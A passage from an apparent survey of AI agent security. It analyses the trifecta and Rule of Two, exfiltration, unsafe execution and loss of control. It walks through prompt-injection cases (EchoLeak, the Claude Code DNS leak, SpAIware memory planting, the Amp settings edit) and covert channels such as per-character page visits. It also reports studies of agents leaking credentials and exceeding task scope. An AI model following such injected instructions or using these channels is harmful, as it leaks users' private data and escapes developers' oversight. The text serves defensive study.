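This attack also exposes a gap in the trifecta. An assistant that can only sort mail lacks external communication, so the trifecta would not flag it. Willison acknowledged in November 2025 that the trifecta covers only data theft, and welcomed the Rule of Two because it also covers changes of state.

After further thought, Willison objected to one of the pairs that Meta permitted. Meta's diagram marked the combination of [A] (untrusted input) and [C] (the ability to change state) as "safe", but an agent with both can do harm even without access to private data. Willison added that an exception for this pair would undermine the rule's simplicity.

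Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that [B] includes access to any sensitive system as well as private data. An agent without [B] may change state and communicate freely only where nothing important to its user's security is at stake, such as in a tight sandbox. Meta also replaced the label "safe" with "lower risk" on all permitted pairs.

The reply answers the objection. If every system that matters counts as sensitive, an agent that can change something important has both [B] and [C], so the rule forbids adding untrusted input. But [B] and [C] are then no longer separate properties, and a developer has to decide which systems matter before applying the rule. TF002 is more direct because it flags untrusted content combined with a destructive tool, whether or not a third role is present.

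It is also unclear whether [C] includes changes to the agent itself. *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a commentary with the same title as Meta's post, tentatively reads "change state" as excluding the agent's internal state, and describes the question as crucial for agents that keep persistent notes. Meta's diagram lists "production settings and configs" under [B], which could include the agent's own settings, but the post does not discuss them.

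Meta's rule also permits [B] and [C] together when no untrusted input is present. Without that input, an injection can't occur, but the agent can still leak the sales figures by mistake, as in Marco's case. Meta acknowledges that the rule does not protect against agents' mistakes or excessive privileges.

### Removing a role in practice

The obvious objection to the fourth step is that many useful agents need all three roles, as an email assistant does. Meta suggests three ways of limiting such an assistant:

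- process email only from trusted senders, which removes [A];
- keep it away from sensitive data and systems, for instance in a test environment, which removes [B];
- let it send only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft, which removes [C].

The last option leaves the sending tool in place and puts a check in front of it. Similarly, Meta's hypothetical travel assistant searches the web and knows the user's private details, but it needs confirmation for every reservation or payment and cannot visit addresses it constructed itself. In such cases, "remove a role" means "put a check on the path", so the protection depends on how reliable the check is. Meta mentions users who blindly confirm a warning, and concedes that the rule fits background processes poorly because nobody is available to approve anything.

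An agent can also change configuration during a session. In Meta's example, it starts with internet access and no sensitive data, then gains access to internal systems after a one-way switch disables communication. This prevents a leak, but text from the internet is still in the agent's context, and an instruction injected there could make it delete or alter internal files unless the harness also restricts its ability to change state.

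### Applying the rules to the five tools

The coding agent's tools can be combined in 31 ways. How many of these each rule flags depends on two judgements: whether the private repository might contain outsiders' text, and how Meta's rule treats the agent's own settings. As before, the shell has every role. A single tool that has all the roles in a rule counts as a flagged combination.

| Rule | Flagged if the private repository holds only trusted text | Flagged if it may hold outsiders' text |
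|---|---|---|
| Lethal trifecta (same roles as TF001) | 18 | 20 |
| Rule of Two, ignoring edits to the agent's settings | 18 | 20 |
| Rule of Two, counting such an edit as a change of state | 19 | 22 |
| Rule of Two, also counting the settings as a sensitive system | 21 | 24 |
| Untrusted input with any change of state or external communication | 22 | 25 |

The shell accounts for 16 of the flagged combinations in every row. Of the 15 combinations without the shell, the trifecta flags only two, or four if the private repository may hold outsiders' text. Restricting the shell therefore matters far more here than choosing between the two rules.

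The rules differ most over two small combinations. One is an agent that reads public issues and edits its own settings. The trifecta does not cover it because the agent cannot read private files or publish anything, but a stranger could still write an issue that persuades it to turn off its confirmation prompts. TF002 may also miss this change because it is reversible. The Rule of Two flags this combination only if the settings count as both a sensitive system and state.

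The other combination is reading public issues and posting public comments. A stranger could use it to publish abuse or a harmful link under the developer's name. The trifecta does not flag this pair, and the Rule of Two flags it only if the developer's GitHub account counts as a sensitive system. If the account does count, the Rule of Two flags the same combinations as the last row, which applies Willison's objection. Willison and Ayzenberg would then disagree only about how to state the rule for these tools.

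### From a flagged combination to an actual flow

The counts show which roles are present together, but whether a forbidden path exists depends on how the harness connects the tools. In the plain agent loop, every result enters the same context, so almost any source has a path to any sink. A harness could instead open the private repository only in sessions where the other tools are switched off, and carry nothing over between sessions. The agent would still have all its roles, but private text would have no path to a public comment.

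A forbidden path can also exist when every session satisfies Meta's rule. Meta applies the rule to one session at a time and treats a fresh context as the start of a new session, so the path might run from one session to the next through the agent's memory file.

Even when a path is open, information may not flow along it in a particular run. For example, an agent might read the salary file and then post only "Fixed in the latest version", which reveals nothing about the salary. The system built by Chen and colleagues records sensitive values as they enter and looks for them in later actions, so it can identify a phone number copied from the user's contacts into an email. Flows are harder to recognise when no value is copied, as in a comment that the developer "earns more than most people in this field". Detecting that flow requires checking the comment's meaning, which their system attempts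 at a later stage.

The success rates in the injection tests measure flows of influence. In the competition, the scenarios placed the attacker's text in the agent's context and gave the agent the means to do harm, yet only about 3 per cent of attempts succeeded. A more resistant model lowers that percentage but leaves the path open. Tests can prove that a path exists by finding a single leak, but they cannot rule out a path, even after thousands of clean runs like Irarrázaval's.

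## Exfiltration: private information reaching the wrong recipient

Exfiltration, as defined above, depends on who receives the private information. Other definitions depend on whether information leaves a system. OpenSSF's *Exfiltration* (2025), for example, uses a US government standard's definition, "unauthorized transfer of information from a system". That wording might not cover the leaked sales figures in Microsoft's example if Marco works for the same company as Priya and reads his mail on the same system. Because an agent often handles information from many people inside one system, it makes more sense to define exfiltration by the recipient.

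Private information can reach the wrong recipient because an attacker steers the agent, as in the Pacman attack, because the agent makes a mistake with no attacker present, as in Marco's case, or because the user authorises a release without understanding what it contains. These causes can overlap. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack in which an injected message made Microsoft Copilot encode private data in a harmless-looking link, which sent the data out when the user clicked it. The click did not make the release legitimate, because the user could not see what they were sending.

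### Summaries, paraphrases and one-word answers

Exfiltration depends on what the recipient learns, so it can happen even if the agent never copies the original text. Suppose an agent reads that its user earns 84,000 dollars a year and writes to a stranger that she makes "a bit over eighty thousand". It has disclosed her salary, even though a search of the message for "84,000" would find nothing.

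A yes-or-no answer can disclose information too. If the stranger asks whether she earns more than 80,000, either answer narrows the range. Twenty such answers can pick out one value from about a million (2^20 = 1,048,576). A single answer can also reveal the whole secret, such as whether a company is about to be sold.

Whether a summary leaks private information depends on its content and on what the recipient already knows. The average salary in a firm of 500 people reveals almost nothing about any one of them, but a member of a two-person team can use the team's average and their own salary to calculate exactly what the other earns.

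*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests research into quantitative information flow, which measures how much information an output reveals about a protected input. This could help distinguish the large firm from the small team, but the amount of information is a poor guide to harm because a single word can reveal a takeover. A more cautious approach is to treat everything derived from private data as private until a check clears it, but this also blocks harmless summaries.

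### Sinks that are hard to list

To block every path to an outsider, a developer has to know every component that can send data out. Email and public comments are obvious sinks, but many others are side effects of features that people think of as reading or displaying. For example, an agent can leak data by requesting a web address with the data added to the end, even if it is only loading an image. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that websites commonly log the addresses visitors request, so an attacker who controls the site can read the added data.

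Other software may load the address even if the agent does not. Messaging apps such as Slack and Telegram fetch link previews. PromptArmor, a security company, warns that this can transmit private data before anyone clicks. It also warns that the agent OpenClaw is exposed by default when people use it through Telegram. Willison (2024) described the same problem in Slack and noted that an app can switch off previews for the messages it posts.

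*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* gives two more examples. Some terminals execute control codes in the text they display, so injected output containing these codes could send data out. The coding agent Devin had a tool that made a local test server reachable from the internet, and injected instructions caused Devin to expose all its files with it.

Logs and error messages are sinks whenever their readers do not have access to the original data. If a database query fails and the error report quotes a customer's record, everyone who handles error reports can see that record. These sinks depend on what other software does with the agent's output, so a developer cannot find them by looking at the agent's tools alone.

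### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by retrieving material from their mailboxes, files and chats. An attack called EchoLeak, which Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, describes on behalf of the researchers who found it, needed only one email from an outsider:

1. The attacker sends a long email with sections on topics such as onboarding and leave of absence, each containing the same instructions. Copilot is then likely to retrieve the email for many different questions. The instructions appear to address the human recipient, so Microsoft's injection classifier does not catch them.
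2. An employee asks Copilot a question, and it retrieves the email along with internal material. Following the instructions, it takes the most sensitive information in its context and adds it to the address of an image.
3. Copilot puts the image in its answer. A filter removes external links written in the usual notation, but it misses a variant that gives the address on a separate line.
4. The employee's browser tries to load the image. Microsoft allows images only from approved domains, but one of these hosts a Microsoft Teams service that will fetch any address passed to it. The service requests the attacker's address and so delivers the secret.

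The employee does not have to click on anything, and the email also contains an instruction for Copilot not to mention it. The researchers reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May. Reddy and Gujral (2025) write in *EchoLeak* that there was no evidence that anyone had used the flaw in a real attack.

Microsoft filtered links and restricted images in Copilot's answers, so it had recognised that the answers could send data out, but it had missed that the Teams service could too. A list of approved destinations protects data only if none of them forwards what it receives.

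### The Claude Code leak

Claude Code asked for permission before running most shell commands, but it ran some apparently harmless ones without asking. *Claude Code*, a post on the security researcher's blog Embrace The Red, describes how the researcher found the list of these exceptions in the program's source code and then asked Claude which of them an attacker could misuse. Claude identified four network diagnostics, including ping, which tests whether another machine responds.

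Before ping contacts a machine by name, the computer must look up the name's numerical address. An attacker who owns a domain can run the server that answers lookups for names within it, and that server receives each name in full. In the demonstration, text in a source file led Claude Code to extract an access key from a local settings file, put it at the front of such a name, and ping that name. The lookup sent the key to the attacker's server, although the command looked like a connection test.

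Anthropic received the report on 26 May 2025 and fixed the flaw by 6 June. The US government's vulnerability database entry, NVD's *CVE-2025-55284 Detail*, attributes the flaw to "an overly broad allowlist of safe commands". The developers had classified ping by what it does to the local machine and missed that it sends data out. Claude Code now has a network sandbox that routes outgoing traffic through a filter meant to allow only approved hosts, but SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* reports that a researcher has found ways around that too.

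### Leaks that leave the answer clean

Someone checking the final answer in either attack could easily have missed the leak. *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. The researchers used an agent that automatically fetched a preview of any page the user mentioned, and the user always asked for a summary. They hid instructions in the page's title, description, body or link text, telling the agent to send a secret from its context to their server. They tested each position with and without redirects, and with the secret whole or split into four pieces. They ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times, for a total of 480 runs.

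The agent contacted the attackers' server in 423 runs, or 88.1 per cent. It never contacted the server in 120 control runs with harmless pages. The final answer stayed harmless in 95 per cent of the successful attacks, so checking only that answer would have missed them.

Splitting the secret made the attack less reliable but harder to spot. The agent contacted the server in 238 of 240 runs when told to send the secret whole, and in 185 of 240 when told to send it in pieces. The first outgoing request contained recognisable secret material in 96.7 per cent of all whole-secret runs and 26.3 per cent of all split-secret runs. Part of this drop reflects failed attacks, but even among the 185 successes, the share was only about a third. A monitor therefore has to compare requests with one another, because a four-character fragment can look like ordinary technical data.

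The high success rate is weak evidence about leading models. The researchers used a small model, qwen2.5:7b, put the secret directly in its context, and gave it almost no safety instructions. They argue that more capable models may be more vulnerable because such models follow instructions better, but Claude Opus 4.5 resisted almost every attempt in Dziemian and colleagues' competition. The finding about clean answers probably applies more widely, since a tool call and a final answer are separate outputs in any agent.

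Lan and colleagues also tested defences against a version of the attack that always worked, running each defence 30 times. An instruction to treat web content as data reduced leakage to 66.7 per cent. Tags marking the content as untrusted had no effect on their own. A list of permitted domains stopped every leak, although the model tried to leak information in all 30 runs. Filters that checked outgoing addresses for secrets also stopped every leak, but the model made far fewer attempts in those runs. This result is harder to interpret because a filter that acts after an attempt should not reduce the number of attempts.

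### OpenAI's check on web addresses

The attackers' domain in that experiment was clearly outside the list of permitted domains. EchoLeak got past such a list. OpenAI also argues against relying on one, because a trusted site may redirect visitors elsewhere and a strict list produces so many warnings that users learn to click through them.

OpenAI's Safe Url mechanism checks the exact address instead of the site. A separate program, with no access to anyone's conversations, crawls the public web and records the addresses it finds. When the agent is about to load an address automatically, the mechanism allows the request if the address is in this record, and otherwise blocks it or warns the user. An address that an agent has just built around a user's secret is very unlikely to be in the record. This check would probably have stopped EchoLeak's image, because it would have applied to the full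 Teams address, including the secret.

Because the check works at the sink, it can stop an agent's own mistake as well as an attack. However, it covers only data in the address, so catching a salary in the text of an email would require another check. OpenAI also does not claim that the check makes a page's content trustworthy.

An agent can also reveal information through its choice of public addresses. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* describes an attacker whose website has 36 pages already in the record, one for each letter and digit. Injected instructions tell the agent to spell out a secret by visiting the page for each character in turn. Every address passes the check, and a 20-character key takes 20 visits. With 1,296 pages, one for each pair of characters, it takes 10. The post suggests preventing repeat visits to the same address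 within a session, which would make long secrets harder to send but would not stop the agent from revealing a yes-or-no answer, which takes only one visit.

The warning again raises the problem of uninformed consent. It shows the user the address, but the user may not recognise the secret in it if the secret is encoded or the address is very long.

### Credentials that spread without an attacker

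Private data can end up in the wrong place without any of these attacks. In *MCPHunt*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave five models ordinary office and programming tasks using eight trusted MCP servers, including a browser, a database and a file system. They planted realistic but fake credentials in the material. A run counted against the agent mainly if the agent read one of these credentials and wrote it across a boundary between servers, tools or locations. The benchmark has 147 tasks, and the five models produced 3,615 runs in all.

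The main result is how often agents copied credentials unnecessarily in tasks that asked for something like a report or script. The rate ranged from 11.5 per cent for GPT-5.2 to 41.3 per cent for MiniMax-M2.7. MiniMax-M2.7 also completed the most tasks, so more capable models were not always more careful with credentials.

The route the data took mattered even more than the choice of model. Across all kinds of task, GPT-5.4 copied credentials in 74.4 per cent of runs that moved material from a browser into local storage, but in 2.6 per cent of runs that produced a document from files. The researchers suggest that browser content is harder to clean because it arrives as a block of text, whereas an agent can leave a password column out of a database query.

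In tasks that told the agent to copy everything, GPT-5.4 included credentials in 51 of 63 runs. Li and colleagues count these cases separately because the agent was following its instructions. A user can authorise a release like this without understanding it. For example, someone who asks an agent to copy a project to a shared folder may not know that one of its files contains a key.

The rates measure how often agents copy credentials to places from which they could leak, and not every such copy is exfiltration. Many of the destinations were local files or databases, and a key copied to a second file on the same laptop may not have reached anyone new. The rates also leave out paraphrases and summaries, because the method detects only exact strings.

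Detailed instructions on what to leave out reduced GPT-5.4's unnecessary copying from 13.9 to 0.3 per cent with no loss of completed work. They helped other models less; with MiniMax-M2.7, copying of all kinds fell only from 50.9 to 26.9 per cent. A general reminder about privacy had little effect on any of the three models tested. In a small trial on browser tasks, a guard outside the model blocked writes containing credentials the agent had read, which reduced leakage from 79.5 to 51.3 per cent.

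### A release check outside the agent

An outsider can also obtain private information through requests that look like normal work. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim et al., September 2026) tests this on agents that hold other people's information. In its main example, Jane's agent has information about Mark's mental health that his ex-wife Emily wants. The agent has instructions to get Mark's consent whenever someone requests his information, so Emily avoids anything the agent would recognise as such a request.

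| Emily's approach | Items leaked with the consent instructions | Items leaked with FlowSeal |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the agent to fill in its section of a shared page | 52.2% | 0.5% |
| List true and false statements about Mark and ask it to delete the false ones | 75.6% | 2.3% |
| Ask for the details on a shared page, and by email for a reply of just "completed" | 43.8% | 2.2% |

The figures come from 105 scenarios, each run three times. Earlier attacks had leaked at most 3.0 per cent against the same instructions. In the deletion attack, the agent writes nothing private, but the entries it leaves show which statements are true. Shim and colleagues count this as disclosure, along with paraphrases and denials, so their measure is closer to the definition of exfiltration than a search for exact strings would be.

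FlowSeal, their defence, puts the decision in code outside the agent:

1. Before work begins, the user or an automatic process registers each private record with its owner and the people who may receive it.
2. As the agent uses its tools, the code keeps track of which records it has read.
3. Whenever the agent tries to write or share something, the code checks the destination. It allows trusted recipients and blocks those on a blacklist.
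4. For any other recipient, a separate model compares the proposed text with the private records and returns one word, SAFE or BLOCKED. It gives no explanation, because an explanation could itself reveal what the records contain.

Emily can no longer avoid the check by disguising her request, because it runs on every attempt to write or share. Shim and colleagues prove that nothing derived from a private record can reach an unauthorised recipient unless the separate model wrongly approves it. That exception matters because recognising a paraphrase still requires a model's judgement. When they replaced the model with a rule that approved everything, the shared-page attack leaked 24.9 per cent of items. With a rule that blocked everything, leakage stayed low but the agent could not complete any of the harmless tasks.

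With the model in place, the agent completed 72.4 per cent of harmless tasks, against 75.9 per cent for the best of the other defences. But in a test where the owner would consent if asked, it shared only 32.7 per cent of the authorised items, compared with 61.0 to 85.6 per cent under the other defences. It shared less because it asked for consent less often.

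## Unsafe execution: untrusted information deciding what is done

In unsafe execution, untrusted information determines what an agent does. This is a failure of integrity, so the information involved may be public. An agent can safely read a stranger's bug report, quote it and use it to find a fault. It fails when it lets the report determine something that only the developer should decide.

### Code, arguments and the choice of call

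Untrusted information can become code or a command, fill an argument of a tool call the user wanted, or determine which call the agent makes. Each case needs a different check, as the example of the coding agent with five tools illustrates.

Suppose a public issue reports a crash and includes a shell command that supposedly reproduces it. The command also downloads and starts the attacker's program. If the agent runs the command, it executes code written by a stranger. Searching commands for dangerous words is unreliable, because an attacker can write the same command in many ways. Running commands in an isolated environment, without network access or the developer's files, limits the damage whatever they contain.

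In another case, the developer asks the agent to delete the old log folder that an issue complains about. The developer wants a folder deleted, but the issue supplies its name, and an attacker could name the folder that holds the source code. Isolation doesn't help because the agent has to work on the real files. A program can instead check the argument by working out which folder the name refers to and refusing to delete anything outside the project's logs.

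Finally, the developer asks only for a summary of the open issues, but text in one issue leads the agent to run the project's own release script. The script would pass both previous checks because the developer wrote it and it takes no arguments, but nobody asked for a release. The harness can prevent this by fixing which actions the task permits before the agent reads any issues. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) describes a design in which an agent that analyses documents receives permission only to read. A malicious document may still influence the agent's reasoning, but any attempt to push code fails. This protection is weaker when the task includes a release, because an issue could still influence when the script runs and how often.

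### Harm without private data

None of these attacks needs access to a secret. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) gives the example of a repository comment that tells an agent to ignore its instructions and delete all files. In a less obvious example, an agent reads a file, processes it and writes the result. Each step is harmless, but together they may let whoever controls the input file write to any file the agent can reach.

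Goel also tested an agent running on GPT-5.1, with tools for reading and writing files, running shell commands, making web requests and running automated pipelines. Without defences, it behaved unsafely in nine of ten runs when repository files contained injected instructions. In a task that required only reading and writing files, it went beyond the task's scope in four of ten runs, typically by using the shell. Ten runs are too few for a precise rate, and newer models resist injection better, but the second result shows that an agent may use a more dangerous tool than it needs.

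Whether an action can be undone determines when it has to be checked. If an agent edits a file under version control, the developer can review the edit later and restore the earlier version. For a payment, a published software package or the deletion of the only copy of a file, a review afterwards may be too late. These actions have to be checked before they happen, and a harness that asks for confirmation only for these actions gives users less reason to approve prompts without reading them.

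Reversible actions, which Invariant Labs' TF002 leaves out, can also do lasting harm. For example, an altered build file can run on a colleague's machine before a developer restores it.

### Faults in the code around the model

All these checks rely on ordinary software, which may have faults. If a harness runs an add-on's set-up code before checking permissions, the check comes too late, however well the model behaves. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) audits this software in OpenClaw, an agent that people install on their own computers. The audit covers the code that assembles prompts, starts tools, loads add-ons called skills, writes to memory and checks permissions.

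The researchers began with the 602 security advisories, or public notices of flaws, that the project published between 31 January and 15 May 2026. They excluded 130 whose fixes they could not recover and 26 that involved no code their tools could scan, which left 446. They used the 229 advisories from before 1 April to write rules for detecting similar flaws, then tested the rules on the 217 later ones.

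They also identified five trust boundaries, places where untrusted data meets a privileged operation, and wrote a yes-or-no question for each.

| Boundary | Sinks | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Text entering the prompt | Prompt builder, memory writer | Can this text safely go among trusted instructions? |
| Data reaching execution | Functions that run commands or code, skill loader | Is this value safe to execute? |
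| Actions on local resources | File and sandbox operations, memory allocation, network interfaces | Does the action stay within its sandbox, path and size limits? |
| Data leaving the agent | Web requests, logs, error messages | Is this address, log line or message safe to send? |
| Requests reaching the agent | Request handlers, web routes, skill installation | May this caller use this function? |

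The boundaries at execution and local resources are most directly relevant to unsafe execution. Outgoing requests and logs mainly concern exfiltration, while writing to memory or installing a skill can change control state. In one advisory, OpenClaw inserted the name of a working folder into the model's standing instructions, so someone who could choose that name could add text to those instructions. The most common type of flaw, with 77 advisories, let someone bypass an authorisation check.

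Two widely used code scanners, Semgrep and CodeQL, detected 21.7 and 13.8 per cent of the 217 later flaws with their standard rules. The researchers' additional rules raised these figures to 66.8 and 75.1 per cent. The new rules worked best on flaws with a recognisable pattern in the code. Semgrep's standard rules found none of the 15 flaws in the full set that involved symbolic links, which are files that redirect to another location. With the new rules, it found 13. Even with the new rules, neither scanner found more than half of the incomplete blocklists, because nothing in the code shows which entry is missing.

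These detection rates are probably too high. A flaw counted as detected if the scanner raised any warning in a file that the fix later changed, even if the warning concerned something else. Rules that raise many warnings will sometimes flag the right file by chance. On OpenClaw's full code in June 2026, the rules produced 3,473 warnings in Semgrep and 3,756 in CodeQL. The researchers inspected 25 warnings from each tool and judged three of each 25 (12 per cent) to be correct. The rules are more useful for helping an auditor decide where to look than for confirming a flaw. The figures also come from a single project, although the five questions apply to any agent with similar parts.

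### Tests of running MCP servers

Tan, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-SandboxScan*, looked for flows by running MCP servers. Their program, SandScope, works in three steps:

1. It places distinctive marker strings in files, in the arguments of tool calls, and in environment variables, which are settings that a program inherits and that often include access keys.
2. It starts the server, asks for its list of tools and calls some of them.
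3. It searches the text that the server returns to the model for the markers, including versions in simple encodings such as base64.

A match is evidence that information passed from a source to a sink. Of 100 popular repositories, the researchers identified 91 that they could try to run. SandScope completed a basic scan of 35, and most of the others failed to build or start. It then tested the 35 more thoroughly, ran 33 of them successfully again, and found 60 flows in 12 repositories.

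The sink in these tests is text that the model reads, so the results show only the first part of a possible path to unsafe execution. Some of the flows are harmless in themselves. For example, one server repeated SandScope's invented repository name in an error message. But if that name had come from a stranger's issue, the stranger's words would appear to be the output of a tool that the developer trusts, and a label attached only to the tool would not show where they came from.

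A server that produces no match isn't necessarily safe either, because SandScope can't detect data that has been summarised or encrypted. To avoid doing damage, it also skips tools whose names or descriptions suggest deleting, writing or executing, which are the tools most likely to matter for unsafe execution.

### Context-to-Execution Integrity

*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proposes CXI, a system that checks a call immediately before it runs. CXI is meant to prevent "authority laundering", in which information that should serve only as evidence gains control over an action. For example, an automated test log may show which file failed, but it should not be able to mark a change as approved. Checking the format of a call does not prevent authority laundering, because an attacker can supply a value in the correct format.

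CXI requires three kinds of authority, which correspond to the three ways untrusted information can act.

| Untrusted information | What CXI requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fills an argument | A trusted source for the value, or a validated release for that argument alone | A file path from a log may fill the path argument but not the approval argument |
| Becomes code | Approval of the exact effect | Trusted code approves particular changes to a particular version of a repository |
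| Determines the call | A permission for this action, with limits on repetition and timing | A log cannot trigger a second database write |

The rule for arguments can be written as

W ↛ X unless W → D → X,

where W is text that an attacker could have written, X is a protected argument, and D is a release that trusted code has validated for that argument.

Before a call runs, a program outside the model records the proposed action in a manifest, which includes the tool's operation, the state of the system it will act on and the current policy. The program checks all three kinds of authority against this manifest and uses up the permission before the call runs. Any later change to the action invalidates the approval, so an attacker cannot get a harmless patch approved and then substitute another. Untrusted text can still be quoted in a comment, but CXI treats it as untrusted again if another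 agent later reads the comment.

Santos-Grueiro compared CXI with simpler checks on 20 attack cases. A check that tracked the origin of each argument stopped 12 of them, and CXI stopped all 20. Both allowed all six harmless cases. In a test on 400 coding tasks, no unauthorised action ran and the agent safely completed 231 tasks. Of the remaining tasks, the program could not parse the model's output in 73, the proposed effect was not authorised in 61, and an authorised action ran but did not complete the task in 35.

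The absence of unauthorised actions shows that the program enforced its policy, but the policy might be wrong. People have to write it by hand, and covering 24 sinks meant classifying 149 fields. An initial review of these policies found 18 problems, including approvals that relied on ordinary prose. CXI also does not check whether an approved effect is a good idea.

### Paying whatever the file says

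Sometimes the user deliberately lets a document determine what the agent does. In one task from the AgentDojo benchmark, the user asks a banking agent to pay a bill stored in a text file. The version in *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) lists a car rental for 98.70 and the account to pay. That version also includes a typical attack, a message added to the file that requests a second payment to another account. A check on the choice of call can stop the second payment, because the user asked for only one.

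The case is harder when an attacker replaces the bill itself with one that lists the attacker's bank account. The agent then makes exactly the tool call the user requested, using details from the file the user named.

*AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) argues that making a payment based on the file is legitimate because the user has delegated the decision to the file. The user's request authorises the agent to trust the file's contents, and the user made that request before the agent read anything untrusted. On this view, the path from the file to the payment is allowed, and the attack exploits a risk that the user accepted.

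The argument for calling the path forbidden is that supplying content doesn't give someone authority over the agent. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) points out that the author of a web page may decide what the page contains but has no right to redefine the user's task. Similarly, the user trusted the rental company to say where the money should go, and an attacker doesn't gain that authority by overwriting the company's file. One could reply that the user named a file, not an author, and that the agent can't tell from the text whether anyone has replaced the file.

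The definition of prompt injection in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) requires both that the instructions come from an unauthorised source and that the resulting action does not serve the user's task. The second condition is ambiguous here, because the payment serves the task if the task is to pay the account in the file, but not if it is to pay the rental company. Paying the rental company is closer to what the user wants, but the agent was told to pay the account in the file. A reasonable policy would therefore treat the path as delegated only if something other than the file confirms the payee.

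Defences that track information flow cannot easily supply this condition. They label each value with its source. The genuine and altered bills come from the same file through the same tool, so a rule that depends only on the label must allow both or block both.

Randori, an agent built by Garby and colleagues, can endorse data from the file, which means deliberately treating that data as trusted for the payment. Both successful attacks on Randori were runs of this case. Without endorsement, Randori blocked the attack but could no longer complete tasks that require acting on a file's contents. CaMeL, another system that tracks information flow, failed on the same case, which its designers consider outside its threat model. Garby and colleagues describe four systems as reaching the same limit, but the failures they cite for the other two involve a different case, in which the benchmark counts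 quoting a hotel review as a successful attack.

The same choice arises when CXI validates the account number. A check on the number's format would accept the attacker's account, while a list of known payees would reject it but also reject every genuine new supplier.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, argue that this problem is general. In their example, an email requests a travel refund and states that the head of department has approved it. The agent should act on the request only if that statement is true, but the email reads the same either way. They conclude that no fixed policy can stop every attack of this kind without also blocking some legitimate requests.

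One test of whether existing detectors could help used 4,200 pairs of emails that differed in a single clause. In one version, the clause claimed an authority that the user had not granted. Two detectors that saw only the emails scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the versions apart; guessing would score 0.5. In a separate test, an automated attacker that adjusted the claims in its messages succeeded in 96.7 per cent of attempts against an email assistant, compared with under 1 per cent for fixed attacks.

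The argument assumes that the agent has no further evidence when it decides, but often it could get some. It could ask the head of department about the refund, compare the bill's account number with earlier payments to the same company, or check a digital signature on the bill. Asking the user to approve the account number is a weaker check, because the user may never have known the correct one. An unsigned first bill from a new supplier remains difficult to verify. Delaying the payment while the user contacts the company would at least keep the decision reversible.

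Coding agents face a similar problem when a developer asks them to install a package by following its README. *You Told Me to Do It* (2026) found that agents follow links in such files and run what they find there, and that attacks often succeed regardless of where the instructions appear in the file. Isolation is more useful here than for paying the bill, because an agent can try out a package on a machine that holds nothing of value, whereas a payment has to use the real account.

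## Loss of control: changes to the agent's own instructions, permissions and limits

Loss of control, in the narrow sense, is an unauthorised change to an agent's control state or to limits such as a sandbox, a network filter or a log. For example, a forged bill could lead an agent to add the attacker to its list of known payees. Paying the bill would cost the user one payment, but adding the attacker to the list would cause every later payment to the attacker to be approved.

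Whether something is control state depends on how the harness uses it. A text file in a project is ordinary data until the harness starts loading it as instructions at the beginning of each session. Many changes to control state are legitimate, such as when a user asks an agent to remember that she prefers short answers. A policy therefore has to specify who may change each item and through which component.

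A change to an agent's instructions, permissions or limits can do more damage than a single bad action because it persists and can disable other checks. Deleting a malicious web page does not remove a memory that the agent saved from it, and someone who examines a later session may find no trace of the attack. The harm still depends on what is changed. For example, a false memory about a favourite colour matters less than an irreversible payment.

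In debates about AI risk, "loss of control" usually means that people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. An altered setting in a coding tool is much less serious, since the developer can restore the setting or close the program. Such a change contributes to the broader loss of control when it removes people's means of noticing or reversing what a system is doing, such as logs, approval prompts and administrators' exclusive access.

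### SpAIware: instructions in long-term memory

ChatGPT can store facts about a user and add them to later conversations. In 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger found that an untrusted web page or document could make ChatGPT store an attacker's instructions. Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* describes how the macOS application then sent everything the user typed, and every reply, to the attacker's server, even in new conversations.

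The attack combined two forbidden paths, one from the web page to the memory and one from the conversation to the attacker. Rehberger reported the first in May 2024, and OpenAI closed the report as a model safety issue, not a security issue. He demonstrated both paths together in June. In September OpenAI blocked the outgoing path in the application, but untrusted content could still write memories. Radware's *ZombieAgent* later described using a shared file to plant instructions in ChatGPT's memory, which again made it leak data whenever the user asked it something.

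Blocking the leak was urgent, but it left the attacker with a lasting influence on the agent. A planted memory can make ChatGPT give false or fraudulent advice even when there is no way to send data out. Embrace The Red advises users to review their stored memories regularly or to use temporary chats without memory. However, users can remove a bad entry only if they recognise it, and it may already have influenced ChatGPT's answers by the time they review it.

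### Amp: a settings change that runs a command

The settings of Amp, a coding agent from Sourcegraph, determined which commands it could run without asking the developer and which MCP servers it would start. Embrace The Red's *Amp Code* explains that Rehberger found in July 2025 that Amp could edit these settings without the developer's consent. Instructions hidden in a source file could therefore make Amp change its settings and then run a program of the attacker's choice. The demonstration only opened a calculator, but an attacker could have used the same flaw to take over the machine. Sourcegraph fixed the flaw within days.

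The decisive step in the attack was the change to the settings, which belongs to loss of control. The attack could be classed as unsafe execution because it ended with a stranger's program running, but a confirmation prompt for commands would not have stopped it, since the settings controlled when the harness prompted. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recommends that agents be unable to modify files of this sort and that any change require a person's approval.

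Developers have not applied this lesson everywhere. In July 2026, Intezer (2026) reported that a malicious change to the configuration of Kiro, another coding tool, could also cause an attacker's code to run. On a machine with several agents, locking an agent out of its own settings is not enough, because one agent may be able to change another's (Willison, 2025, commenting on Rehberger's later work). The rule must cover the control state of every agent on the machine and every tool that can write to that state, including the shell.

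### Summaries that replace the user's request

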